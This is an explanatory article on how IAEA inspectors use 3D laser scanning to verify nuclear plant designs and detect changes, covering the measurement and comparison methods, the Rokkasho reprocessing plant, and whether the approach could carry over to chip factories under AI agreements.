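# 3D laser scanning for baseline verification and change detection in nuclear facilities, and whether it would work in chip factories

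## What do inspectors check about a plant's design, and why?

Three-dimensional laser scanning is a surveying method in which an instrument sweeps a laser beam around a room and records the position of every point the beam hits. Builders use it to document existing structures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear programmes, uses it to find alterations to nuclear plants. Its inspectors scan part of a plant, keep the scan, and compare it with a later one. Their instrument is the 3D Laser Range Finder (3DLR), which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) adapted for this purpose.

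The IAEA uses safeguards to check that states do not misuse nuclear material and plants for weapons. As part of these safeguards, inspectors confirm on site that an operator has built a plant as the state declared and has kept it that way. This is called design information verification (DIV), and inspectors did it before they had laser scanners. Chip factories might also come under inspection in a future agreement on artificial intelligence. Whether the same approach could work there is a much newer question, and the answer so far rests mostly on inference.

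### Why an extra pipe matters

Most safeguards work is accounting. Operators record how much uranium or plutonium enters, leaves and stays in a plant, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. But these records cover only declared material. If an operator feeds in unrecorded uranium through an unrecorded valve and withdraws the product the same way, the accounts still balance. The IAEA's 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* describes accounting as the main defence against the diversion of declared material, and design verification as a significant contributor to detecting undeclared production at a declared plant.

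This matters at enrichment plants, for example. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs depend on, and enrichment raises that share. In a centrifuge plant, fast-spinning cylinders partly separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238 in uranium hexafluoride gas. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators pipe many together into a cascade. Header pipes carry gas into the cascades and carry the enriched product and the depleted remainder out to stations where workers connect and disconnect the transport cylinders. A plant that makes reactor fuel could make weapons material if its operator repiped the cascades so that the product of one fed the next. IAEA inspectors therefore look for rearranged piping, added valves and new points for feeding or withdrawing gas, including on unannounced visits to the cascade halls.

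A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium and uranium in used reactor fuel from the radioactive waste. The fuel is so radioactive that the work takes place in shielded rooms called cells, many densely packed with vessels and pipes. Once the plant starts up, people can no longer safely enter the most radioactive cells. An extra pipe in such a cell could let plutonium solution bypass the tank where the operator and the inspectors measure it, and an extra vessel could hold unrecorded material. The IAEA's companion guide to reprocessing plants gives additional pipes as its example of a change inspectors need to rule out.

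Better measurement would not remove the problem at a large plant. Measurement uncertainty tends to be a fixed share of the quantity measured, around 1 to 2 per cent according to the same guide once sampling effects are included. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and all its measurements are 1 per cent off in the same direction. The error would be 80 kg. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary sets the "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, at 8 kg. For high enriched uranium, which contains 20 per cent or more uranium-235, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235.

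The glossary also shows how much time a state could save by misusing a plant. Turning low enriched uranium into finished metal weapon components would take an estimated three to twelve months, while starting from pure compounds of high enriched uranium would take one to three weeks. Plutonium still inside used fuel would take one to three months, and pure plutonium compounds one to three weeks. These estimates assume that every other facility the state needs already exists and works, but they help explain why, under the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), short routes to a weapon that involve misusing enrichment or reprocessing get higher detection goals and so more inspection effort.

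### From the questionnaire to the end of the plant's life

Safeguards agreements give inspectors their access. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement of some type in force. The IAEA says its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Design checks are a sizeable part of this work. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, reports 676 of them between July 2021 and June 2022, alongside 2,262 inspections.

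The process starts on paper, ideally before there is a building. Durst, Metcalf and colleagues (2009), in *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification*, set out the sequence as former inspectors and specialists from the US national laboratories knew it. Since a decision by the IAEA's board in 1992, a state has had to send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build. The operator supplies the details and the national authority passes them on, using a standard form called the design information questionnaire. It covers:

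- the plant's purpose, capacity and location;
- its layout, and the form, location and flow of nuclear material through it;
- the features that bear on accounting, containment and surveillance;
- the procedures for keeping track of the material.

The state must update the form when it plans a modification that matters for safeguards.

The next step is design information examination, which inspectors do at their desks. They check whether the declaration is complete and consistent, compare it with engineering drawings, photographs and even magazine articles, and send questions through the national authority. They use the results to decide where to measure material, where to put seals and cameras, and what to verify on site. The examination can reveal contradictions, but it can't detect a false declaration that matches the other documents, because inspectors have not yet compared any of them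 with the plant itself.

The first physical check therefore happens during construction, and it can begin before anyone pours concrete. Inspectors photograph foundations, walls and ceilings as they are built, take dimensions, trace pipe runs and note each place where a pipe passes through a containment wall. They also look for rooms, basements and trenches missing from the drawings. Construction of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan began in 1996, and many of its process buildings have up to four basement levels. Inspectors visited about every three months at first, then monthly once workers were installing vessels and pipes.

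The timing of inspections matters because some parts of a plant are easy to see for a few months and then nearly impossible for decades. Inspectors can ask to enter a reprocessing cell before the operator closes it for good, and can then seal its entrances. If engineers need to go back in, an inspector can watch the work and reseal the cell afterwards. Without that chain of custody, the original check loses much of its value.

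During the examination the IAEA also draws up an essential equipment list for the plant. The glossary defines it as a list of the equipment, systems and structures essential for operating the facility, and it picks out the items that may influence the plant's status, function, capabilities or inventory. For an enrichment plant the IAEA's examples include:

- the centrifuges themselves;
- vacuum pumps;
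- cold and chemical traps;
- specialised power supplies;
- mass spectrometers, which measure the mix of isotopes;
- any equipment that limits the production rate.

The list is separate from the one that safety regulators use. Inspectors use it as a benchmark for later changes, so if it omits an important item, nobody has marked that item as something to watch. The IAEA officer responsible for the plant has to keep the list current, and Durst and colleagues recommended that the IAEA update its lists.

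After start-up, inspectors re-verify the design at least once a year, typically during the annual check of the nuclear material inventory. A change in the plant's nominal capacity, or a move to a new phase such as shutdown, can trigger another check. The IAEA's safeguards manual, as Durst and colleagues quote it, calls for a limited number of objectives on each visit. At a reprocessing plant, inspectors sample the less important structures and equipment at random and pick a different subset each time, because checking everything would overwhelm both them and the operator. An alteration in a low-priority area could therefore go unexamined for more than a year.

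The right to verify continues until the IAEA determines that the plant is decommissioned for safeguards purposes. Operations must have stopped permanently, the nuclear material must be gone, and the operator must have removed the essential equipment or made it inoperable. In practice, the right depends on access. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors were back in Iran and had verified the design of many of the facilities unaffected by that June's military attacks, but that restoring full inspections needed more engagement.

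### Tape measures and Polaroids

For most of the history of safeguards, inspectors did all this with hand tools. They measured buildings with construction tapes and, later, handheld laser distance meters. They walked through process areas with the operator's drawings, counted vessels, followed pipes by eye, made sketches and took Polaroid photographs. On the next visit they compared the old photographs with what they saw. Inspectors used this method at Rokkasho from 1996 until 2002, and Durst and colleagues judge it reasonably effective for the early stages, when inspectors were checking large architectural features and possible routes for removing material.

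It worked less well for rooms full of pipes. A photograph records one viewpoint, and a sketch records only what the inspector thought was important. To compare either with a drawing, the inspector has to read piping, electrical, structural and vessel-fabrication blueprints, and many IAEA inspectors had no such engineering training. They also did not always have the drawings and earlier reports with them in the plant. Durst and colleagues concluded that the whole activity relied heavily on the individual inspector's training, knowledge and experience. Two competent inspectors could record the same hall differently, and a later inspector might not be able to tell whether a valve was new or had been missed the year before.

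The workload made this worse. In 2007 the IAEA applied safeguards at 949 facilities, and the workshop estimated that about 30 of those were under construction or starting up. It proposed three fairly modest remedies, all meant to produce a record that did not depend on who had made it: blueprint-reading courses at about $100,000 for a year, digitizing the old Polaroids so software could compare them with new pictures, and wider use of the 3DLR.

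### Chip factories and agreements on AI

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips by building up circuits layer by layer on thin silicon discs called wafers. Production takes place in a cleanroom, a hall where the air is continuously filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The production machines are called tools. A lithography tool projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. An etcher then cuts the pattern into the material underneath, other tools add new material, and the cycle repeats many times. Chipmakers project the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

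Fabs come into discussions of AI agreements because developers train the most capable AI systems on very large numbers of specialised chips. If governments agreed to limit such training, they could check compliance partly by knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. It also considers a high-tech alternative, chips that can attest their own location. The *Summary* (2026) of that work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres do not train AI and the chip supply chain has bottlenecks that make it easier to secure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides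 a full treaty text, including approaches for locating and monitoring existing chips.

Other proposals emphasise different measures. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes special verification hardware inside data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre for privacy-preserving computations. Uppsala University (2026) drew on the record of arms control, where international institutions have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as treaty parties that inspect one another. It concluded that continuous monitoring of computing should come first, with on-site inspection as a backup. Periodic scans of a fab would be part of on-site inspection.

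If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article with notes, is the proposal that deals most directly with chip factories. Its notes argue that monitoring production is feasible because there are so few sites. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips for AI, and one company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants support.

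The measures described above (chip counts, cameras, location checks and verification hardware) do not include laser scanning, and the case for checking a fab's layout is an inference from nuclear practice. A chip count is only as reliable as the declaration of how many chips exist, and that declaration begins at the fab. An operator who secretly added lithography tools, or converted a line for older chips to make advanced ones, could produce more chips than inspectors knew to look for. This would be like undeclared production at a declared enrichment plant, and it would give inspectors a reason to record which tools are in a cleanroom and return to check them.

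## How does a laser scan become a baseline, and how is a change found?

To check whether anyone has moved a tool or added a pipe, an inspector needs two records of the room that can be overlaid, even if different people made them a year apart. A laser scanner makes these records by measuring up to several hundred thousand distances a second.

### Measuring a distance with light

The most direct method is to send out a short pulse of laser light and time the echo. The light covers the distance d twice, so

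d = cΔt / 2

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between sending the pulse and receiving the echo. A wall 10 m away returns the pulse after about 67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). To measure that wall to the nearest millimetre, the electronics have to resolve about 7 picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. This is hard to do with a single pulse, so pulse scanners average many of them. They can reach hundreds of metres, but models from the mid-2000s typically made no more than about 30,000 measurements a second.

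The 3DLR's scanner came from Zoller + Fröhlich (Z+F), a German company whose instruments measure phase instead. The laser stays on, and its brightness rises and falls in a regular wave. The reflected light rises and falls at the same rate, but it lags behind the outgoing light because of the time it spent travelling. RP Photonics' *phase shift method for distance measurements* gives this lag, the phase shift φ, as 2π times the time of flight times the modulation frequency f. The time of flight is 2d/c, so

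d = cφ / 4πf

At 30 million cycles a second (30 MHz), a lag of one full cycle corresponds to 5 m. A lag of 0.4 cycles looks the same as a lag of 1.4 or 2.4 cycles, so the surface could be at 2 m, 7 m, 12 m or any further step of 5 m. This repeat distance, c/2f, is the ambiguity interval.

A lower-frequency wave has a longer interval but gives a coarser measurement. Suppose the electronics can resolve one part in 8,000 of a cycle. A 3 MHz wave then has an interval of 50 m and a resolution of about 6 mm, while a 30 MHz wave has an interval of 5 m and a resolution of about 0.6 mm. Phase scanners combine such waves to get both long range and fine resolution. If a wall is 12 m away, the 30 MHz wave alone can't distinguish that distance from 7 m or 17 m. The 3 MHz wave rules those out, and the 30 MHz wave then gives the distance to about 0.6 mm.

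A surface beyond the longest interval still produces a reading, but the distance is wrong. With a 50 m interval, a wall at 53 m appears to be at 3 m. Z+F has since lengthened the interval, and LiDAR News' *Z+F IMAGER 5016* (2017) put it at 365 m for that model. Bucksch, Lindenbergh and van Ree point out that the main attraction of phase measurement is speed. This matters to inspectors who have to finish in a working plant.

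### From distances to a point cloud

To cover a room, the scanner spins a mirror that sweeps the beam through a vertical circle, while the whole head turns slowly about an upright axis. Each measurement consists of a range r, a horizontal angle α and an elevation angle β. Software converts these into a position:

x = r cos β cos α

y = r cos β sin α

z = r sin β

Together, the positions form the point cloud. The scanner also records how strongly each point reflected the beam, and these values form a reflectance image. *Realistic 3D Reconstruction*, by Abmayr, Härtl and colleagues, describes the Imager 5003, a scanner built by their company, Z+F. The paper compares the reflectance image to a black-and-white photograph. An operator can look at the image straight after the scan to see what the scanner captured.

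The spacing between neighbouring points is the range multiplied by the angular step in radians. A step of 0.02 degrees is 0.00035 radians, which gives a spacing of about 3.5 mm on a surface 10 m away that faces the scanner. The spacing grows in proportion to distance, and it stretches further on surfaces that the beam hits at a slant. The Imager 5003 lets the operator choose how many points to measure per full turn, with these results:

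| Points per turn | Angular step | Spacing at 10 m | Spacing at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.018° | 3 mm | 16 mm |
| 10,000 | 0.036° | 6 mm | 31 mm |
| 1,250 (preview) | 0.288° | 50 mm | 251 mm |

Abmayr and colleagues report that the 10,000-point setting is the most popular for industrial sites and takes a little over three minutes per full scan. At that setting, a pipe 30 mm across and 50 m away would receive roughly one column of points. The scanner might measure each point to within a few millimetres, but nobody could work out the pipe's diameter from them. What a scanner can document therefore depends on point spacing as well as range and accuracy, and an inspector who needs to see small tubing has to bring the scanner close to it.

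Edges cause a different problem, which surveyors call mixed points. The beam has some width, so at the edge of a pipe, part of it hits the pipe and the rest continues to the wall. The scanner can combine the two echoes into a single point between the pipe and the wall, where there is nothing. Software can remove some of these points. A room full of pipes has more edges than an empty hall, so it will tend to produce more mixed points.

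### Occlusion, and why one scan is not enough

The beam stops at the first solid surface it meets, so the scanner records nothing behind it, which is called occlusion. In a plant, a vessel can hide a whole bank of pipework, and even a pipe in plain view has no points on its far side.

To capture surfaces hidden from one position, operators move the scanner and scan again. In *Industrial3D*, Yin, Yue and colleagues (2026) scanned seven working water-treatment plants in Hong Kong. They planned scanner positions around the available walkways, corners and gaps between machines. Operators then checked the preview and added positions where pipe loops, groups of valves or pump assemblies were still hidden. Each room typically took several hours, so the time needed for one scan is a poor guide to the time needed for a baseline. A narrow gap between a tank and a wall may still be empty in the point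 cloud if the scanner can't be placed with a view into it.

### Registration

Each scan has its own coordinate system, with the scanner at the centre. Registration puts all the scans into a single coordinate system. Operators can do this with targets placed where several scans will capture them. Z+F's software finds the centre of a chequered target measuring 10 by 20 cm after the operator clicks somewhere on it. Three shared targets are enough to fix the position and orientation of one scan relative to another, provided they don't lie in a straight line.

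The alternative is to match the overlapping surfaces themselves. The standard way to do this is the iterative closest point (ICP) algorithm, which dates from 1992. It looks for the rotation R and the translation t that minimise

E(R, t) = Σ ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

where pᵢ is a point in the scan that has to move and qᵢ is the closest point to it in the scan that stays put. In words, the software turns and shifts one cloud until the squared distances between paired points add up to as little as possible. It can't do this in one go, because at first many of the pairs are wrong. So it works in a loop:

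1. Start with the two scans roughly aligned.
2. Pair each point in the moving scan with its closest neighbour in the other.
3. Calculate the rotation and translation that minimise the sum for those pairs, and apply them.
4. Form new pairs and repeat until the sum hardly falls any more.

This works well for merging scans that operators made on the same day, when nothing has moved. It is less reliable when the scans are a year apart and the purpose is to find what has moved, because the algorithm treats a real change as an error to be reduced. If a tenth of the points belong to a machine that somebody moved 50 mm, and the software pairs every point correctly, the best least-squares shift is the average displacement, 5 mm. After alignment, the machine would appear to have moved 45 mm, and the other nine tenths of the room would appear to have moved 5 mm the other way.

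*Change Detection on Points Cloud Data Acquired with a Ground Laser Scanner* (Girardeau-Montaut, Roux and colleagues, 2005) reports that ICP doesn't converge when the two clouds differ too much. The team found this while developing comparison software with the French electricity company EDF, which had been scanning its facilities intensively for ten years. They fixed it by ignoring any pair of points further apart than a set distance and aligning the scans on the remaining points. This requires enough unchanged surface, spread well around the scene, such as the walls and floor of an office. Yin and colleagues list the lack of such stable reference surfaces as one of the features that distinguish working industrial plants.

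Fixed targets avoid the problem if they don't move. Lague, Brodu and Leroux (2013), in *Accurate 3D comparison of complex topography with terrestrial laser scanner*, bolted targets to rock in a New Zealand river canyon and surveyed them five times in almost three years. The mean error over 231 target positions was 2.4 mm. The errors above 5 mm came from surveys in wind and rain and from temporary targets on poles, some of which had probably slipped. Published errors for outdoor sites of a similar size without permanent targets were mostly 2 to 8 cm. A plant room is smaller and sheltered, so inspectors should get smaller errors there even without permanent targets, but they would still have good reason to install them.

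### The JRC's three stages

The JRC designed the 3DLR to compare two 3D models of the same place. *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, a paper by Jung, Lebrun and other IAEA and JRC staff, describes three stages.

Inspectors first build a reference model by scanning the area from as many positions as its complexity requires, then registering and merging the scans. Jung and colleagues recommend the best available conditions for these scans, with fine point spacing, low noise and several views to fill in occluded areas, because every later comparison depends on this model. Any hole or error in it remains until someone replaces the model.

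Inspectors next verify the reference model against the operator's declaration. If the operator has a computer-aided design (CAD) model of the plant, the software can compare the scan with it. If not, inspectors can measure features in the point cloud, such as pipe diameters and container heights, and check them against the engineering drawings. They can also measure distances that a tape measure could not reach. Durst and colleagues describe the comparison with drawings as manual work.

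If inspectors skip this stage, an undeclared pipe that is already in place at the first scan becomes part of the baseline, and every later comparison will correctly find that nothing has changed. Change detection can only show that a plant still matches its reference model, so someone also has to confirm that the model matches the declaration. Design files for that check may be hard to get. Yin and colleagues had design models for at least three of the rooms they scanned, but the files belonged to the plants' owners and design contractors, so the researchers left a public comparison of scan and design for later.

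Re-verification is the stage that inspectors repeat. They choose an area, scan it again and register the new scan to the reference model. The software then calculates how far each element of the new scan lies from the reference and colours it by that distance to produce a displacement map. The inspector sets the detection threshold, and the software marks anything that exceeds it and can save the location and extent of each marked area to a log. The software detects only that a surface has moved, appeared or gone, so the inspector has to ask the operator what each change is and why it happened.

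The new scan doesn't have to come from the same position as the old one, or even from the same model of scanner. Unlike a photograph, a point cloud records where surfaces are in the room, so once software has registered the two clouds, the tripod's position no longer matters for surfaces that both scans captured. This is very useful for an inspectorate that returns to a plant for decades and replaces its equipment along the way. However, a different position leaves different areas in shadow, and a noisier scanner requires a higher threshold for detecting change.

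### What the 3DLR could do

Durst and colleagues report that the 3DLR had a range of 50 m at first and 80 m later. It could represent dimensions to about 1 mm, and a scan typically took three to five minutes. The software highlighted areas that had changed by about 1 cm or less. The improved Mark-II model of 2008 cost an estimated $150,000 to $200,000 per unit, plus about $10,000 for a workstation for merging and reviewing the scans.

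The scanner can represent dimensions as finely as 1 mm in a single scan, but the tolerance for comparing two scans is 1 cm. Each scan has its own errors, and there is also a registration error between the two. *Trends in detecting changes from repeated laser scanning data* notes that, in general, errors from separate surveys add up in a comparison, which often makes it hard to tell real change from measurement error. Inspection planners should therefore use the 1 cm figure.

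Jung and colleagues say the system can detect any structural change, even a minor one. *3D Laser-Based Scene Change Detection for Basic Technical Characteristics / Design Information Verification*, a 2010 technical sheet, likewise claims in its abstract to help find minute changes in complex industrial scenes. These claims are fair for a surface that both scans captured well and that moved by more than the threshold, but they are too strong for a whole room, because part of it will always be in shadow.

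Newer scanners haven't changed this very much. Zoller + Fröhlich's *Terrestrial 3D laser scanner* page lists ranges of up to 365 m, but in a crowded room the nearest pipe usually blocks the view well short of that distance. Newer scanners aren't always more accurate, either. The Leica BLK360 that Yin and colleagues used measures 360,000 points a second with an accuracy of 4 mm at 10 m and 7 mm at 20 m.

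### How large does a difference have to be before it counts as a change?

The simplest way to make a displacement map is to measure the distance from each point in the new scan to the closest point in the old one. Girardeau-Montaut and colleagues did this for two point clouds from inside a power plant, with 850,000 and 612,000 points. They first divided the space into nested cubes so that the software only had to search near each point. The comparison took 21 seconds on a laptop of the time, and a little over nine minutes for two clouds of 12 million points. An inspector could therefore have a rough answer before leaving the site.

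The measured change is approximate because two scans never hit exactly the same spots. Lague and colleagues tested this on simulated flat surfaces with 1 mm of noise. When nothing had moved, closest-point methods still gave an average change of 0.5 to 0.9 mm on dense clouds. With sparser clouds, the false displacement could reach half the point spacing. A true movement of 4 mm was measured as 2.6 mm when the points were 1 mm apart and as 6.2 mm when they were 10 mm apart. Errors of this size don't matter for finding a new tank, but they do if the detection threshold is a few millimetres.

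Some changes are hard to detect from closest-point distances because of the geometry. A straight pipe that slides along its own axis almost entirely overlaps its old position, so it shows almost no displacement except at its ends. A thin tube fixed flat against a wall is never further from the old wall than its own diameter, so an 8 mm tube stays below a 10 mm threshold along its entire length. A pipe that has been removed leaves no points in the new scan, so a search from new to old may find only a bare wall that was already in the reference model. To detect missing objects, the software must also search from old to new.

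Lague and colleagues designed Multiscale Model to Model Cloud Comparison (M3C2) to deal with the noise and give a threshold for each location. They wrote it for eroding cliffs and riverbeds, but nothing in it is specific to rivers. At each test location, the software fits a small plane to the surrounding points to find which way the surface faces. It then places a narrow cylinder through the surface at right angles, averages the positions of the old and new points inside it separately, and takes the distance between the two averages. In the simulated tests with points 1 mm apart, this recovered the true displacement to within 0.003 mm on average, with a scatter of 0.15 mm.

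Averaging also makes it possible to say how uncertain the result is. The smallest change that counts as significant with 95 per cent confidence, which Lague and colleagues call the level of detection, is

LoD₉₅ = ±1.96 × (√(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂) + reg)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the old and new points along the axis of the cylinder, caused by scanner noise and surface roughness. n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of old and new points in the cylinder, and reg is the registration error. If the level of detection is 5 mm, a measured difference of 3 mm could easily be error, while one of 16 mm is a real change.

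If both scans of a painted steel surface have a spread of 2 mm and 25 points in the cylinder, the square root is √(4/25 + 4/25), or 0.57 mm. (The formula strictly applies to more than 30 points, but Lague and colleagues found that it works well with more than four.) With a registration error of 3 mm, the level of detection is 1.96 × (3 + 0.57), or about 7 mm. With a registration error of 1 mm, it is 1.96 × (1 + 0.57), or about 3 mm.

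If the inspectors instead leave the registration error at 3 mm and collect four times as many points, the square root halves to 0.28 mm, but the level of detection only falls from 7.0 to 6.4 mm. Averaging more points reduces random noise but not the registration error, which shifts every point in the neighbourhood the same way. This matches the canyon results of Lague and colleagues, who could detect changes down to 6 mm at best over ranges of 50 m. The 3 mm registration error they assumed accounts for 5.9 mm of that.

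The 3DLR's figure of one centimetre seems about right by the same formula. With the noise and point counts from the example, a 10 mm threshold allows for a registration error of about 4.5 mm, which seems plausible for scans that inspectors take on separate visits, possibly with different instruments. This is an inference, because the 3DLR used a threshold chosen by the inspector, not the M3C2 formula.

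The formula assumes that the registration error is the same everywhere and in all directions, but the shift caused by a small rotation error grows with distance. A misalignment of 0.01 degrees shifts a surface by 1.7 mm at 10 m from the pivot and by almost 9 mm at 50 m. With a single threshold for a long hall, an inspector could see false alarms at one end and none in the middle. Raising the threshold would remove them, but it would also hide small real changes everywhere. Even if the assumptions held perfectly, some unchanged places would exceed a 95 per cent threshold by chance, which matters when a scan covers thousands of objects.

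### Places missing from the baseline

This comparison only works for surfaces that appear in both scans. If the reference model has no points in some area, the software cannot establish whether that area has changed. A closest-point search will still return a distance, because every point has a closest neighbour somewhere. Girardeau-Montaut and colleagues saw this on a building site, where an excavator's shovel hid some of the ground in one scan and had moved by the next. Their software marked the newly visible ground as changed, although there was no earlier measurement of it.

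They solved this with a depth map. For each scanner position in the first survey, the software stores the distance to the nearest surface in every direction. To test a point from the new scan, it looks up the stored distance in that point's direction. If the new point is closer to the scanner than the old surface was, the beam in the first survey passed through that spot without hitting anything, so the object there is new. If the new point is further away, the old surface blocked the scanner's view of that spot, and the software labels the point as hidden. When there are several scanner positions, a clear view from any one of them is enough to show that the object is new. The test needs a margin for measurement and registration errors, which they set between 3 and 10 cm for indoor scans.

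A hidden point may appear because a surface has moved back from the scanner, which is a real change, or because something in front of an unchanged surface has gone. Girardeau-Montaut and colleagues suggest using a third scan to tell these cases apart, and otherwise leave the decision to an operator who knows the scene.

M3C2 handles gaps more simply. If one scan has no points in the cylinder, the software calculates no distance and leaves that part of the map blank. Either way, the map needs separate categories for changed, unchanged and unknown. If unknown areas are the same colour as unchanged ones, an inspector will mistake missing data for evidence that nothing changed.

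The software can run the depth-map test only if it knows where the scanner stood and which scan each point came from, so an archive that keeps only the merged cloud lacks information needed for later comparisons. A pipe found where the baseline had a shadow can't count as evidence of a violation, because it may have been there all along. An operator who wanted to hide something would do best to put it where the baseline has no data. Inspectors can guard against that by recording the gaps when they make the reference model and checking those places by eye, both then and on each return visit.

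### Can software recognise the equipment?

A displacement map shows where a surface has changed but not what object caused the change. An inspector at an enrichment plant wants to know whether a change is a new valve, a ladder or a cable tray. If software could label everything in a scan, it could list the suspicious changes first, and it might also check a scan directly against the essential equipment list.

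Yin and colleagues tested how close this is. Five experts spent about 754 hours sorting 612.7 million points from the Hong Kong plants into 12 classes, such as pipes, valves, pumps and beams. Yin and colleagues then trained several recognition methods on 11 areas and tested them on two other areas. They also tried Point-SAM, a general model for dividing up 3D scenes, without training it on the plants.

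The score they used is intersection over union. For valves, it is the number of points that the software correctly labels as valve, divided by the number that either the software or the experts labelled as valve. Suppose that a scan has 100 valve points and the software labels 100 points as valve, of which 60 are right. The score is 60/140, or 43 per cent. The mean over all 12 classes gives each class equal weight, however rare it is. These are the results for the trained method with the best mean score, and for Point-SAM when it received a few example points for each class:

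| Class | Best trained method | Point-SAM, no plant training |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular beam | 95% | 42% |
| Tank | 99% | 21% |
| Pipe | 78% | 27% |
| Valve | 47% | 2% |
| Pump | 44% | 4% |
| Tee (a T-shaped pipe junction) | 3% | 5% |
| Strainer (a filter in a pipe) | 0% | 9% |
| Mean of all 12 classes | 56% | 16% |

Trained methods recognise large, common objects well but small fittings poorly. Another such method scored 92 per cent on pipes and 0 per cent on valves. Fittings are harder partly because they are rare, with about 215 beam points in the scans for every strainer point. Also, more than 80 per cent of the points on the rarer objects lie on cylindrical surfaces that look just like pipe, and occlusion often hides the details that would tell them apart.

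This is the opposite of what safeguards need. A person can easily notice a large new tank, but inspectors in a cascade hall look for added valves and new connections, and a new branch from an existing pipe would often involve a tee. Missing labels are less of a problem for finding changes, because the displacement map doesn't depend on recognition, but they are a serious problem for any scheme that would let software check off the essential equipment list by itself.

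A different approach is to have AI agents write their own modelling code. *From Point Clouds to Engineering Models* (Du, Nousias and colleagues, 2026) tested five such agents on scans of 128 real places, with 45 minutes for each. The agents had to turn each point cloud into a model made of separate, labelled components. They could measure the scan, build parts in a design program, look at the result and correct it.

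The agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol fit the scans best. Its models came within 5 cm of 95.6 per cent of the scanned points and had the highest mean intersection over union, 63.2 per cent. Du and colleagues then checked whether the models made sense as structures, for example whether walls met at their joints and beams rested on supports. An agent using Claude Opus 5.5 did best on these checks, but it passed all of them in only 37.5 per cent of the scenes. Typical failures included labelling a door as a wall. The agents could correct a poor fit by measuring how far the model was from the scan, but they couldn't detect a wrong label that way. Results also got worse as scenes got bigger, although running a smaller AI model as a team of agents recovered much of the loss.

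These scores don't transfer directly to nuclear plants. The 128 scenes were building interiors, bridges, tunnels, facades and historic buildings, none were process plants, and a fit of 5 cm is several times looser than the 3DLR's threshold. But the agents needed no training on labelled scans of each site. That could matter to inspectors, since few operators of sensitive plants would hand over hundreds of millions of labelled points. For now, either kind of software could help an inspector decide which marked changes to look at first, but the inspector would still have to look at the ones it labelled as ordinary pipe.

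## What happened when inspectors scanned the Rokkasho reprocessing plant?

The best-documented use of the 3DLR was at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, where the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), planned to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. The IAEA's nearest experience was at the older Tokai plant, which handled around 100 tonnes a year. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) calls Rokkasho the largest challenge the agency had faced.

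According to a paper for the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, accounting would not be enough at that scale, so the plant needed extra systems for inspectors to confirm it was running as JNFL declared. Such systems monitor particular tanks and pipes, so inspectors first had to know that these matched the drawings.

### An early start with hand tools

IAEA inspectors began checking the plant's design in the mid-1990s by reviewing drawings at JNFL's business office in Tokyo, according to Durst and colleagues. The drawings stayed on a computer inside an enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the Japanese authorities. Inspectors checked whether the design fitted the declared capacity and looked for routes someone could use to remove nuclear material. Although they started early, they had less influence than they might have hoped, because JNFL's contracts made design changes very difficult and, as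 Ehinger and Johnson admit, the IAEA could not yet state what it needed.

The work moved to the site in 1996, when Durst and colleagues say construction began. Nuclear Engineering International gives the start of construction as 1993, which may refer to earlier work on the site. Inspectors checked the depth of the excavations before workers poured the basements, because an undeclared basement could hold an undeclared process. JNFL set up a team to work with the inspectors and lent one of its experts to the IAEA in Vienna, so inspectors usually knew which parts of the site were ready.

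Even so, the inspectors could not check everything. Ehinger and Johnson report that inspectors ranked the design features by importance, verified some completely and sampled others at a low random rate. JNFL had to calibrate hundreds of vessels, and the IAEA judged that a little under 100 of them mattered for safeguards.

### Scanning the process cells

The IAEA office responsible for Rokkasho asked the JRC to develop the scanner, according to *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010). The first prototype dates from 2002. By then the inspectors had moved on from walls and basements to cells full of pipes and vessels.

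Inspectors took the scanner into a cell, scanned from several corners and sketched where the tripod stood for each scan. In their on-site office, they merged the scans on a workstation, measured features in the merged model and compared it with the drawings. Durst and colleagues say that fieldwork became mainly data collection, and that inspectors did most of the checking in the office.

Scanning was a big improvement on sketching. In a few minutes, a scan recorded every pipe in view, including those the inspector had not thought to measure. An inspector who later had doubts about a pipe could examine it on screen without returning to the cell. Durst and colleagues judged that even a partly blocked scan held more detail than an inspector could capture by observation and drawing.

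The problems were mostly practical. Construction went on around the clock, and cells often still contained scaffolding and tarpaulins that blocked the view when inspectors wanted to scan. A baseline made with scaffolding in place would have lacked data for the pipes behind it, and later scans would have shown a large, meaningless change once workers took it down. Inspectors therefore needed to scan each cell after workers had cleared it and before JNFL closed it, and they relied on JNFL to tell them when to come. Durst and colleagues describe the communication as generally excellent, but inspectors could easily miss the chance to scan at a plant with a less helpful operator.

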